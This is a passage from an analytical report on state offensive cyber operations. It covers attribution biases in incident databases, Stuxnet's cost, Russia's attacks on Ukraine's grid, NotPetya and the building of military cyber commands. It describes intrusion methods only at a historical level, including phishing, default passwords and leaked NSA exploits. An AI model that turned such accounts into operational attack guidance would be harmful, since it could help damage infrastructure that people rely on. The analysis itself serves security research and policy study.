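Some newcomers have since spied more ambitiously. *Cyber on the Geopolitical Battlefield*, by the security company Recorded Future, identified at least twenty actors from thirteen states outside the main four in 2025. A group linked to the United Arab Emirates used a zero-day against a Turkish defense organization. Indian groups that had concentrated on Pakistan and other neighbors stepped up their spying on European diplomats in 2024. A group probably linked to Vietnam's government targeted Chinese cybersecurity researchers, after earlier targeting carmakers and foreign governments.

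Most of the disruption Recorded Future saw was crude. While India and Pakistan exchanged missile strikes for four days in May 2025, volunteers on both sides defaced websites and flooded them with traffic. Thai and Cambodian activists did much the same and also leaked stolen data. A pro-Algerian group published the personal and financial records of millions of Moroccans, and Moroccan activists retaliated. Counting these activists as arms of the state would add as many as six governments to the list of those with an effect operation. But Recorded Future acknowledges that it is unclear how much governments coordinated the activity, so the list should probably stay as it is.

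### Which way the biases push

Security companies write most of the reports behind these databases, partly to win customers. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, in *A tale of two cybers*, examined 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from companies and 71 from independent research centers. They argue that companies prefer to publish on unusual techniques, prominent victims and attackers whom their customers already fear. Activists and charities can seldom afford the companies' protection, so the companies take less interest in attacks on them. Only 82 of the company reports, or 13 percent, discussed a threat to such groups, and 22 made it their main subject.

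This affects which states appear in the counts. When companies attributed attacks on civil society, they blamed China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centers blamed those three in 6 of 17. The other 11 involved Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Mexico, none of which the companies had named. The centers are also biased, since they look specifically for attacks on civil society, and 17 cases is a small sample. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a database built only from company reports would miss some states entirely.

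The counts also depend on where the companies are located. EuRepoC finds that actors in the United States make the most attributions, mostly to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Within the EU, the largest share comes from Slovakia because a large security company has its headquarters there. The Council admits that its tracker overrepresents victims in English-speaking countries and in places with English-language media.

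Western operations get less publicity. Izycki found only 13 documents on American state hacking, compared with 75 on Chinese, but those 13 described targets in 68 countries, while the 75 described targets in 61. Six documents on British hacking covered 61 countries. A few revelations of very broad campaigns are a poor basis for estimating how many operations a country runs. Version 2.0 of the dyadic dataset contains more American incidents than other databases, which suggests that searching harder can fill some of the gap.

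Successful espionage is the largest omission, and by its nature nobody can measure it. Snake, a Russian malware network, gives some idea of the scale. When the FBI announced in 2023 that it had disrupted Snake, the network had operated in some form for at least twenty years and was active in more than fifty countries, according to Fendorf's *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*. Even after discovery, a long campaign may add only one or a few entries. Chinese hackers often exploit one flaw in a widely used product against many organizations at once, and EuRepoC can record this only as a single operation with unspecified victims.

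Other errors push the totals up. Different companies may give the same hackers different names, and researchers who fail to match the names will count them more than once. EuRepoC's count also rose after February 2023 partly because it had widened its rules, as Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath (2025) explain in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*. The table gives the likely direction of each error.

| Source of error | Number of operations | Number of states | Share of the main four |
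|---|---|---|---|
| Companies favor rich victims and familiar adversaries | Too low | Too low | Too high |
| Western operations get little publicity | Too low | Slightly too low | Too high |
| Successful spying stays hidden | Much too low | Too low | Unclear |
| A campaign with many victims counts once | Too low | Little effect | Probably too low |
| Researchers count one group under several names | Too high | Little effect | Probably too high |
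| Researchers treat independent activists as state hackers | Too high | Too high | Unclear |
| Databases widen their rules or search harder | Growth looks too fast | Growth looks too fast | Unclear |

The number of states that spy is almost certainly higher than 34, and the four probably account for less than 77 percent of operations. For example, if the Council's tracker captured half of the four states' operations but only a fifth of everyone else's, the four states' true share would be about 57 percent. Those capture rates are invented, but a gap of that size is plausible given how differently companies and independent centers report. The four would still be far ahead of most other states.

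The count of states that have caused open disruption is probably more accurate, since disruption is harder to hide than spying. Victims may still keep quiet about it or blame a state attack on criminals. Rottinger and colleagues report that analysts suspect Chinese state hackers have begun to use ransomware as cover.

### Whether few operations mean little capability

States with cyber forces but no known operations may still be capable of attack. The strength of the evidence against this depends on how likely a capable state would be to act and be noticed. Suppose that half of these states could carry out a destructive operation. If a capable state had a 20 percent chance of doing so visibly within a decade, ten years without a known operation would lower the probability that any one state is capable only from 50 to about 44 percent. With a 90 percent chance, it would fall to about 9 percent.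 In peacetime, a 20 percent chance is probably more realistic for a democracy whose military needs permission from parliament, so its inactivity is weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

A capable state may also see little to gain from an attack, and one that wants to coerce a rival has good reason to doubt that hacking will work. Victims made concessions after only 2.8 percent of the incidents in version 2.0 of the dyadic dataset, down from 4.5 percent in the previous version. Both percentages amount to about 12 cases, so the 167 additional incidents appear to have added almost no concessions.

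A known operation is also not reliable evidence of home-grown skill. Izycki classes 13 of the 29 states as relying on private vendors for their operations, and finds that 85 states bought intrusion tools from such vendors. Some of these states could be unable to continue if a vendor withdrew its support. Software for spying on dissidents' phones also does not enable a state to shut down a power station.

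War provides better evidence than peacetime because it gives governments a motive to attack and weakens the legal and diplomatic reasons not to. India and Pakistan were already firing missiles at each other in May 2025, so fear of provoking the other side is a less convincing explanation for the weak cyberattacks during the conflict. Recorded Future judged some claims exaggerated, including posts on Pakistani social media that hackers had shut down 70 percent of India's power grid. The weak attacks suggest that neither country had a destructive option ready that it was willing to use. The conflict lasted four days, which is very little time to break into a particular grid, so either country might have been able to prepare one given longer.

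Investigators can sometimes find preparations for an attack that has not happened. In 2023 they detected Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, on American military networks in Guam. EuRepoC has a category for attackers who take control of a system without misusing it, and Rottinger and colleagues think Chinese intrusions of this kind may be preparation for later attacks. Repeated discoveries of such access would suggest that a state is holding back from attacks. But access alone is incomplete evidence of this, because intruders must also know how to use it to cause the effect they want.

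Failed attacks show that a government was willing to act but lacked the skill or met a better defense. The 2025 attempt on Poland's energy system is an example. Databases miss many such cases. A country whose hackers repeatedly tried and failed to enter a foreign power company would have no entry in EuRepoC for those attempts, just like a country that never tried.

A lack of reported operations can also reflect a loss of public interest. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, an opposition group, disrupted railways carrying Russian military supplies toward Ukraine but later attracted much less attention. In an interview with Hear This Idea, Smeets was unsure whether the group had lost its ability to operate or people had stopped following it. The same uncertainty applies to small states that few researchers watch.

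Changes in the law may offer the clearest test of whether a state lacked the skill for offensive operations or only the permission. Recorded Future reports that Japan and South Korea are revising their laws and doctrine in ways that prepare for a more offensive posture. If a military begins effective operations within months of receiving permission, it probably had the skill already. A delay of several years, with heavy recruitment and spending, would suggest that it had to build the capability first. Outsiders may not see the operations, so some of the evidence would have to come from budgets, job advertisements and the results of joint exercises with allies.

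## What past destructive operations required

According to published histories, Stuxnet took years of work by spies and engineers as well as programmers. Some later attacks did more damage with much less work, but the attackers had little control over where the damage occurred.

### What went into Stuxnet

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) puts the development of Stuxnet at five years, which covers the whole campaign up to its discovery in 2010. If work began in about 2005 and the first version reached Natanz in late 2007, the attackers had a usable version after roughly two years and spent the rest of the time changing it.

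Smeets writes that a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic also collected intelligence on the centrifuges, and that the United States and Israel used this intelligence to update and install the code. Smeets told Hear This Idea that they tested the code repeatedly on a copy of the Natanz setup, built with centrifuges from Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. Nuclear scientists and other specialists had to make sure that the copy was accurate.

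Hackers could not have learned all of this by breaking into computers. Cornell researcher Rebecca Slayton points out in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that engineers often pass on the knowledge needed to run an industrial plant without writing it down. Her example is how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges. Getting such information usually takes human spies, who are expensive and can be caught. She considers intelligence the operation's main expense.

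These requirements favor states that already have good spies and engineers. Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, used the case to argue against the popular idea that the internet gives weak states an advantage over strong ones. He concluded that turning code into a working weapon is so complex that attack is harder, and defense more feasible, than most people assumed. But Natanz was an unusually demanding target, with no internet connection and machines that few outsiders had seen. Long (2017) argues that the relative ease of attack and defense varies with the target.

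### The cost to each side

Estimates of Stuxnet's cost range from about $20 million to $1 billion. Both figures appear on Graham Cluley's security blog, where a reader's comment attributes the lower one to Costin Raiu, a former research director at the security company Kaspersky. Slayton put the cost in the hundreds of millions. The figures may not cover the same things, since Raiu's estimate was for creating the malware, while Slayton's included the spying.

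Scholars lean toward the common belief that attacking is cheaper than defending in cyberspace but have reached no consensus, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). Slayton (2017) set out to test that belief in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* and argues that asking whether attack is cheaper makes sense only for a particular operation between particular opponents. For each side, she subtracts the cost of pursuing success from the value of achieving it, then compares the two results.

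For Stuxnet, one researcher estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran spent tens of millions. She also finds that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year.

The difference in costs matters less because the program was worth far more. Suppose its value was $10 billion to each side, and the attackers spent $300 million and the defenders $30 million. Subtracting costs from value leaves $9.7 billion for the attackers and $9.97 billion for the defenders, a difference of under 3 percent. Slayton herself thinks leaders are unlikely to have focused on costs, and warns that a determined adversary may be willing to pay them.

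Whether Stuxnet was worth its cost depends on how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program. Slayton puts the delay at less than three months, while Lewis (2020) repeats a claim of a year and a half to two years. If the program's value accrued evenly over time, even a three-month delay would be worth up to $2.5 billion, several times the probable cost of Stuxnet. On these numbers, Stuxnet was expensive but could have been a reasonable purchase for a government that could afford it.

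Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, and that Iran's security measures were cheap because the plant was already isolated. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, answers that researchers also study unusual events that are influential. She agrees that her figures are uncertain and calls them order-of-magnitude estimates.

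Better figures would be hard to get because intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost. Slayton asked an organizer of the NSA's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts it takes to break in. The organizer replied that they did not collect such data and that the exercise was too artificial to be a good source.

Valeriano's objection is strongest against treating Stuxnet's cost as typical of sabotage. That cost covered damaging one guarded plant for years while making the damage look like an accident. An attacker who does not mind being noticed can skip much of that work. Breaking into networks without sabotaging them can cost very little. Smeets reports that a Russian group spent just over $95,000 on infrastructure to hack people involved in the 2016 US presidential election, though that figure excludes salaries.

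### The attacks on Ukraine's power grid

Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian grid are a better guide to ordinary industrial sabotage. Maschmeyer reconstructed two of them from technical reports and interviews in Ukraine. On May 12, 2014, Sandworm, the Russian military hacking unit, began emailing employees of Ukrainian energy companies from a hijacked server at a Portuguese university. The messages contained general information about Ukraine's railways, and someone opened the attachment. The hackers then took five months to find a way into the control systems and another fourteen months to learn how to operate them.

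On December 23, 2015, Sandworm's operators entered commands by hand that disconnected about 30 substations run by Ukrainian power companies. They flooded the companies' telephone lines with calls and, ninety minutes later, deleted data to slow the repairs. About 230,000 people lost power. Staff switched to manual control and restored the supply within six hours. All the companies had noticed the intrusion months earlier but had done nothing about it, so Sandworm was lucky to get as far as it did.

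For the next, more ambitious attack, Sandworm wrote malware that could switch circuits automatically and disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. Shortly before midnight on December 17, 2016, the malware cut 202.9 megawatts at a substation near Kyiv. This time the grid operator was ready and restored power manually in 75 minutes. The part of the attack that could have caused lasting damage failed because the hackers made a basic mistake. They had not allowed for the control system reversing network addresses when it carried out commands.

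A new version of the 2016 malware appeared after Russia's full-scale invasion. In April 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team and the Slovak security company ESET announced that they had stopped an attack on high-voltage substations. The hackers had been inside the network since at least February. That October, Sandworm cut power by sending commands through a utility's own control software, according to a 2023 report by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Russia was firing missiles at cities across Ukraine the same day.

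| Attack | Known preparation | Effect | Length of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 19 months | About 30 substations disconnected, 230,000 people without power | Up to 6 hours |
| December 2016 | 12 more months, or 31 from the first emails | One substation near Kyiv, 202.9 megawatts | 75 minutes |
| April 2022 | About 2 months inside the network | None, according to the defenders | None |
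| October 2022 | About 4 months inside the network | Unplanned outage during missile strikes | Not disclosed |

The 2016 and April 2022 attacks on Ukraine's grid achieved less than the 2015 attack, even though they used more advanced tools. Better defense explains much of the difference. By 2016 the grid operator had seen the 2015 attack, and by 2022 Ukraine had several years of practice and help from foreign companies. In 2016 the attackers also made their task harder by relying on complicated software that they could not fully test on the real grid. The successful attacks in 2015 and October 2022 used functions already built into the control systems.

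The October 2022 attack is the most worrying of the four because, according to Mandiant, Sandworm may have developed the part aimed at the grid equipment in as little as two months. But by then the group had been studying Ukrainian energy companies for eight years. Russia also had advantages that few other attackers would have, including a widely shared language, spies in Ukrainian institutions and Russian technology in many of the plants. A newcomer attacking an unfamiliar grid would probably need much longer.

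Utilities may not always be able to limit the damage through manual control. Maschmeyer attributes the quick recovery in 2015 to staff at Soviet-era facilities who could switch the power back on by hand. A more automated utility, or one with too few people to send to its substations, could take longer to restore power after the same attack.

### Cheap attacks and leaked exploits

Wiping office computers requires none of this engineering knowledge. The Iranian-linked attackers who hit Saudi Aramco in August 2012 did not need to understand how to pump oil. The company put the number of wiped computers at about 30,000, 50 percent more than Smeets did. The attack was costly and embarrassing for Saudi Aramco, but oil production, the part of the company that matters most to the rest of the world, continued because separate systems ran it.

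Two attacks in 2017 reached much further with the help of American exploits. That April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Less than a month later, North Korean state hackers used one of the exploits in WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment. It spread from computer to computer around the world and badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It earned very little money, which Smeets blames on technical problems and poor development. A British researcher halted most of the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran.

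NotPetya followed on June 27. According to Maschmeyer, Sandworm needed only six months to adapt existing malware. Sandworm hid the malware in an automatic update to Ukrainian accounting software, whose maker had not updated its servers since 2013. From there NotPetya spread by itself, partly by using leaked American exploits. It displayed a ransom demand, but no key existed to recover the files.

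NotPetya did a great deal of damage for so little preparation. Maschmeyer reports an estimate that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine, though the figure comes from one anonymous expert who extrapolated from personal experience. He also puts the loss at about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's gross domestic product for the year. NotPetya affected organizations in 65 countries, including the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The United States later sanctioned leaders of Russian military intelligence and indicted six of its officers.

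Sandworm probably did not plan all of this. Security researchers concluded that the group had underestimated how far the malware would spread. Smeets partly disagrees, because he thinks the hackers must have known it would not stay in Ukraine. Either way, they could not choose which computers the malware would destroy after releasing it.

The leaked exploits therefore saved both groups the work of finding their own way into hundreds of thousands of computers. They did not help the groups choose which of those computers to attack, or stop the attack once it had begun. The main exploit also worked only on computers whose owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft released in March 2017, a month before the leak.

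### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer explains results like these with his *subversive trilemma*. Hackers want speed, intensity and control, but improving one tends to make the others worse. *Speed* is how soon an operation takes effect after work on it begins. *Intensity* combines how badly it affects each target with how many targets it affects. *Control* covers both the hacked system and the consequences of manipulating it.

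The trade-offs arise because hackers must work secretly in systems that belong to someone else. If the victim notices them, it can remove the malware and fix the flaw they used. Working faster leaves less time to study the system, which makes mistakes and discovery more likely. Attacking more computers gives more people a chance to notice. Limiting the effects requires extra study and testing, and often means leaving some possible targets alone.

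Ukraine called its 2014 presidential election unexpectedly, so Russian-sponsored hackers had only two or three months to prepare an attack on it. Four days before the vote, they disabled computers at the Central Election Commission. But in their hurry they had overlooked the commission's backups, and staff restored the system in time.

The best evidence for the trilemma is probably a comparison of NotPetya with BadRabbit, which Sandworm released in October 2017. The two shared most of their code, but BadRabbit did not spread automatically and its encryption was reversible. It took twelve months to prepare, twice as long as NotPetya, and reached only about 200 targets. The improvement in control was still modest, since 65 percent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia.

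Stuxnet also fits the theory reasonably well. Its makers wanted severe, tightly controlled effects on one plant, and they accepted years of delay to get them. They lost some of that control when they gave the 2009 version more ways to spread.

The grid attacks are weaker evidence than Maschmeyer suggests. He counts 31 months for the 2016 attack by starting from the same emails as the 2015 attack. If the count starts after the first blackout, the second attack took twelve months and was the faster of the two. His indicators of control also include whether the attack produced its effect and how quickly the victim recovered, so an attack that meets a good defense will score badly on control even if the hackers gave up no control to gain speed or intensity.

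Maschmeyer says the trade-offs hold when everything else stays equal. A team with more skill or better tools could improve on all three at once, which may be what happened between 2015 and October 2022. An article in War on the Rocks attributes US Cyber Command's slowness to an organizational structure inherited from the NSA, which is used to patient spying, and argues that the technology does not require operations to take so long. If that is right, some of the delay in past operations came from habits that a state could change.

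Later events have also weakened one of Maschmeyer's supporting arguments. He doubted that Russia was using Ukraine to test weapons for future use, partly because Sandworm had not used its grid-attack tools again by 2021. In 2022, the group tried to use a new version of them.

The larger dispute is over how useful such operations are to governments. Healey (2022) argued that Maschmeyer ignored several key factors when he judged their usefulness to be limited. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that states can use cyber operations for many purposes, but that they tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. That is plausible for a government trying to win a war or change another country's policy, but less relevant to an attacker whose only goal is damage.

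### Damage without precision

Smeets compares an untargeted operation to smashing the window of any parked car, and a targeted one to robbing a particular moving car. He told Hear This Idea that someone who did not care much about the exact effect or timing could carry out an untargeted operation after a single hacking course. Western militaries usually care about both, and must also make a strong case beforehand that the operation will not harm anyone else, whereas Russia accepts far more risk of such harm.

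Two recent operations came closer to the harder standard. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a group called Predatory Sparrow, which many analysts link to Israel, took about $90 million in cryptocurrency from the Iranian exchange Nobitex and sent it to addresses from which nobody could recover it. In January 2026, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, President Trump said that American "expertise" had turned off most of the lights in Caracas. The top US general also credited US Cyber Command with helping to clear the way. Neither man explained how the lights went out, and there were also airstrikes that night, so it is hard to judge how much the hackers contributed. If they did cause the blackout, they achieved the kind of timing that Smeets considers difficult.

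But an actor with no allies to protect and no fear of sanctions would not need such precision, and would consider NotPetya's spread to 65 countries a success. Langner (2016) argued that the barrier to becoming a notable cyber power is low because most relevant targets are poorly defended, and that many prominent attacks have used nothing as sophisticated as a zero-day. NotPetya supports his argument, since it did more economic harm than either of the first two grid attacks and took a fraction of the time.

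Smeets accepts much of this. An interviewer asked him what would happen if someone who wanted only to cause as much damage as possible gained all of Russia's or America's hacking capabilities. Smeets had no doubt that such a person could cause havoc, especially by attacking hospitals and water systems in many countries at once. But he was less sure how much even the United States could reliably do. He noted that officials with access to secret information disagree about how well past operations worked. Former defense secretary Ash Carter thought those against the Islamic State were often not very effective, while some generals thought the opposite.

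The pumps, relays and controllers in two plants may have little in common. This made stray copies of Stuxnet harmless, and it also hinders an indiscriminate attacker who wants to cause physical damage. Dragos, an industrial security company, analyzed the 2016 malware and thought its most destructive technique would be very difficult to use at scale. An attacker who does not care which plant breaks gains a great deal by choosing the easiest one, but must still learn enough about it to break it. Breaking many plants at once would require repeating much of that work or finding equipment that they all share.

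Russia's behavior during the war in Ukraine is some evidence of what a state does when it has few reasons for restraint. According to Smeets, its hackers began in 2022 with a wave of simple, disposable programs that wiped data and were quick to write. Later they put more effort into helping the army, for instance by breaking into security cameras whose footage could help it use drones. This suggests that indiscriminate wiping was of limited use to a military that could fire missiles, though a terrorist group without missiles might value it more.

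The attack on Poland's energy system in December 2025 shows how much an attacker can do with poorly protected industrial equipment. Poland's national incident response team, CERT Polska, reported that the hackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. At the farms they disabled control equipment, in some cases after logging in with default passwords, and cut the link to the grid operator. The farms kept generating electricity, and the heating stayed on. The hackers permanently damaged some equipment, but to cause a blackout they would also have had to shut down more generation than the rest of the Polish grid could replace.

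## How governments built cyber forces and where they stalled

Sandworm had been studying Ukrainian energy companies for eight years when it cut the power in October 2022. Most military cyber forces founded since 2007 have far less experience, and some have never run an operation. In the 2022 book *No Shortcuts*, Smeets argues that founding a command is easy compared with making it work, and that governments underestimate the time and money this takes.

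### What a working force needs

Smeets sorts the requirements into five groups, abbreviated as PETIO: people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organizational structure.

He considers people the most important, and a force needs more than hackers. It needs analysts to look for software flaws, developers to write code, testers, operators to carry out the intrusion, and administrators to keep its own systems running. Support staff register accounts and buy tools from private companies. "Targeteers" propose targets, estimate the harm to bystanders and make sure the operation will not interfere with another. Specialists in the target's country or organization predict how its staff will react. Strategists work out what an attack is meant to achieve, since wiping an Iranian oil company's server may not change Iran's foreign policy.

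Lawyers take part throughout. When US Cyber Command planned Operation Glowing Symphony, a 2016 campaign to disrupt the Islamic State's use of the internet, legal experts helped specify whom to notify, what to check and who had to authorize it. This requirement applies mainly to governments that want to stay within the law. Smeets told Hear This Idea that Sandworm seems to work without oversight from legal officials, so a similar force could need fewer people.

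Smeets thinks exploits get more attention than they deserve. He cites the researcher Jason Healey's estimate that the US government probably kept dozens of zero-days a year in 2015 and 2016, not hundreds or thousands. Rob Joyce, who then ran the NSA's hacking unit, said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Known flaws often suffice because owners are slow to install patches, and an attacker who knows a network better than its owner can usually find some other way in.

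But Joyce was describing an agency that has the resources to be persistent. A weaker force may gain more from a good exploit because it lacks the staff to study each victim for months. North Korea's WannaCry attack would probably have done far less damage without the exploit leaked from the NSA. Even so, an exploit usually provides only a way in. The intruder may still need to gain administrator rights, avoid detection and have something useful to do on the network.

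The toolset is the software that puts an exploit to use. Attackers mostly use existing programs, including ones the victim already runs, because these attract less notice, according to *No Shortcuts* (2023), a review of Smeets's book by the Dutch colonel Peter Pijpers in Militaire Spectator.

A force might also get exploits and tools from an ally, but Smeets thinks this seldom makes sense. The two governments would have to agree on how to use them, and the provider would have to be sure that nobody could use them against it. He thinks it is usually better to help the ally develop its own skills. Jake Sepich, a graduate student who reviewed the book in American University's *Book Review*, objects that some software is common only in an adversary's country, so allies could share flaws in it at little risk to themselves. The accounting program that spread NotPetya, for instance, was widely used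 in Ukraine. The objection is reasonable, but an ally that received an exploit would still have to do most of the work itself.

Infrastructure includes the servers and web addresses an attacker uses in an operation and usually abandons if it fails, as well as preparations that last much longer. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, maintains a database of computers used by engineers and system administrators in network operation centers around the world, because these people have broad access to the networks they run. In 2010 and 2011, GCHQ broke in stages into the core of Belgacom, a Belgian telephone company, and could then intercept the communications of people using their phones abroad. A new command starts without such a database or the years of spying that produced it.

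A force also needs a cyber range, a simulated network on which operators train and test their tools. Smeets told Hear This Idea that many European ranges cost a few million, while the US Army is investing a billion in one. The US has more people to train, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap. A billion dollars is about $160,000 for each of the roughly 6,200 people in US Cyber Command in late 2018, while a $3 million range for a command of 300 would be $10,000 each. A cheap range can reproduce only a small part of a real network, and even a good one has limits.

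A force relies on its organizational structure to fit these parts together and keep its staff. Military habits can get in the way. Armed forces prefer fixed procedures, which make behavior predictable and help keep it legal, but hacking depends on surprising the other side.

### Training, staffing and the loss of skill

Some countries believe they can prepare an operator for a cyber command in six weeks, while others have concluded it takes at least a year. Even a year may not be enough if nobody knows what to teach. Smeets points out that many of the best hackers learned partly by playing with computers as children or going to hacker camps, experience that is hard to turn into a military course.

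People also forget skills they do not use. A unit that carried out an impressive operation might be unable to repeat it ten years later, even with the same staff. According to the review in American University, Smeets thinks a force can improve in three ways: individuals learn through practice, the organization becomes more effective as it grows, and better technology makes new things possible. A force with no operations to run will have trouble learning through practice, whatever its budget.

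Staff totals are therefore a poor measure of the ability to attack. Smeets notes that Germany's command looks large, but that many of its members essentially work in IT. Blessing reports that Estonia's Cyber Command, founded in 2018, planned to have 300 people by 2023. Relative to population, that is about 12 times as many as US Cyber Command had in 2018. But the Estonian command took over the defense ministry's IT services and the military's communications battalion, and it also included a strategic communications center and a headquarters company. Presumably far fewer of its staff could break into a foreign network.

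### Why commands spread faster than skill

Political scientist Michael Horowitz's *adoption-capacity theory* offers one explanation for the gap between the number of commands and the number of attacks. Horowitz argued that a military innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or requires an organization to change a lot. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require major organizational change. Suicide bombing is cheap, but some established armed groups never adopted it because it did not fit the way they already worked.

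A government can create a cyber command with little money or organizational change, by giving a signals unit new duties and a new name. The theory therefore predicts that commands will spread quickly, as they did. Making a command effective is harder, though the cost is still modest by military standards, since a billion-dollar cyber range costs about as much as ten modern fighter jets. The military must also recruit unusual people, let them experiment and give them access to secret intelligence. The theory therefore predicts that real capability will spread slowly, and mainly to countries whose intelligence services already work this way.

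Blessing's data are consistent with what Horowitz's theory predicts about money. Doubling a country's military spending per soldier was associated with a modestly higher chance of founding a first force, but nearly three times the chance of later raising an existing force to a larger, specialized command. The second estimate rests on only 14 cases, and the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.6.

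The theory explains the timing less well. Blessing points out that it predicts Estonia would have moved toward a full command well before 2018, prompted by the opening of US Cyber Command in 2010 and the 2012 reports about Olympic Games, the program behind Stuxnet. Estonian officials discussed both events, but neither led them to create a command.

### How the size of a military matters

Blessing divides the building of a cyber force into stages. In *introduction*, a state creates its first unit. In *modification*, it changes which part of the military the unit draws on, for example by moving it from a support branch to a body that serves several services. In *expansion*, the unit becomes a specialized command within a larger one. In *full implementation*, it becomes a command that answers directly to the top of the defense establishment. States can skip stages.

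| Stage | States that went through it, 2000–2018 | Average length Blessing reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first force | 148 | 17.6 years |
| Introduction | 58 | 10.2 years |
| Modification | 7 | 6.2 years |
| Expansion | 12 | 4.9 years |
| Whole process, to full implementation | 17 | 16.4 years |

Some of these averages look too long. Blessing counts only 10 states with a force in 2007 and 25 in 2010, so most of the 58 could not have spent ten years in the introduction stage by the end of 2018. The calculation may give extra weight to states that stayed in a stage for a long time. The figure of 16.4 years is also misleading. Three of the 17 states went straight from having no force to having a top-level command, so for them the "process" can only be the years before they had a force, probably counted from 2000, when the data begin. The process took 9 years in Estonia and 19 in the United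 States, the two cases Blessing studied most closely.

By the end of 2018, 31 of the 61 states with a cyber force were still at the introduction stage, meaning they had made no major change to the arrangement they started with. This does not prove that their forces were weak.

Larger militaries tend to found cyber forces earlier but can take longer to implement them fully. Blessing simulated two militaries that differed only in size, one with about 750,000 soldiers and the other with about 40,000. After ten years, the large one had roughly a 50 percent chance of having founded a force and the small one about 5 percent. After fifteen years, the chances were over 95 percent and under 30 percent. Once both had a force, the small military eventually became more likely to reach full implementation, but this result is less certain because few states had got that far.

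Blessing argues that large militaries have more money and people to risk on an experiment, but also more factions that want to control it. In the United States, a 1997 exercise and an early 1998 intrusion into Pentagon networks led officials to ask who was in charge of defending those networks. The armed services raced to set up their own units. The Air Force nearly won sole control of a new task force, but the other services backed a plan to put it under the agency that ran the Pentagon's networks, partly to stop the Air Force from gaining influence. The Air Force later tried and failed to put its own command at the center of the military's network operations. US Cyber Command opened in 2010 and became a top-level command only after a decision in 2017.

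Estonia's military services were already short of people for their existing duties, so they did not fight over the cyber work. Military leaders worried that a cyber command would take money and staff from the army, so the command's supporters presented it as a way to save money. Much of the opposition came from middle managers in the defense ministry, who feared that IT services would get worse under military control. Mihkel Tikk, an official whom soldiers, civilian IT staff and ministry leaders all trusted, spent several years bringing them together. The outgoing defense chief also wanted to finish setting up the command before the next chief, whom one former official called a "tank guy," took over.

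Estonian officials wanted a cyber command to improve coordination and shorten the chain of command. They also wanted to show NATO that Estonia was dealing with cyber threats itself, so that allies would keep sending troops and aircraft instead of computer experts. These motives had little to do with attacking anyone, and a government that holds them can consider its command a success even if the command never breaks into a foreign network.

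### When the law allows practice

The table compares Estonia with five other countries. The American entry covers only US Cyber Command, because Stuxnet is usually attributed to intelligence agencies.

| Country | Military cyber force | When it may attack | Early known effect operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Task force 1998, US Cyber Command 2010 | Peace and war, with broader freedom since 2018 | Islamic State, 2016 |
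| Netherlands | Task force 2012, Defense Cyber Command 2015 | Mainly in armed conflict | None by the command alone |
| Estonia | Signals battalion 2009, Cyber Command 2018 | Few public details | None known |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Force 2020 | Peace and war | Few public details |
| Iran | Command 2010 | Few apparent limits | Saudi Aramco, 2012 |
| North Korea | By 2000 | Few apparent limits | Sony Pictures, 2014 |

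Western governments keep cyberattacks under close political control. In *Offensive cyber operations*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, Skingsley (2023) examined nine NATO states and found that all nine reserve the decision for the highest levels. Finland's president can approve an operation. Belgium requires a cabinet-level decision for operations that support the military. Denmark's defense ministry can authorize an operation, but parliament must agree if the expected damage resembles that of a conventional attack.

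A cyber force's ability to gain experience depends more on whether it has work to do in peacetime than on how senior an official must approve its operations. Canada's signals intelligence agency needs the defense minister's approval and the foreign minister's consent for an "active" operation, and it may not cause death or bodily harm. But it can disrupt foreign terrorists, criminals and hostile spies in peacetime, so its staff can use and improve their skills.

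The Dutch cyber command's mandate is primarily for armed conflict, and Smeets told the podcast Hear This Idea that it has never been deployed independently. Pijpers, who teaches at the Netherlands Defense Academy, calls the command a paper tiger. He argues in Militaire Spectator that it has no legal basis outside a conflict for preparing an operation, so it cannot train properly or give its people challenging work, and good people leave.

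A wartime mandate also delays access to targets. Even a group as experienced as Sandworm spent months inside Ukrainian networks before each of its two attempts to attack the power grid in 2022. A command that could begin operations only when war broke out would probably need at least as long, unless an intelligence service had already broken into the right networks.

Dutch intelligence services do have peacetime powers. In June 2021, the Netherlands expanded the ability of its civilian and military services to disrupt certain targets, not only to spy on them. In December 2022, parliament received a bill that would let them hack faster, with tighter supervision. These changes strengthen services that already had experience and do little for the command. The label "paper tiger" may therefore fit the command but not the Dutch state as a whole.

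The weakness of the command matters more now that war in Europe seems possible. NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), the Dutch government's annual threat assessment, warns that for the first time in many years the country could realistically be drawn into a large war through NATO's collective defense clause. It also describes countries that use cyberattacks to prepare for and support physical attacks. In such a war, the Dutch government might need its command to carry out, at short notice, operations the law had not let it practice. The assessment adds that more and more states beyond China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have or are developing offensive cyber programs, though it does not say how many.

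### Sharing people with the spies

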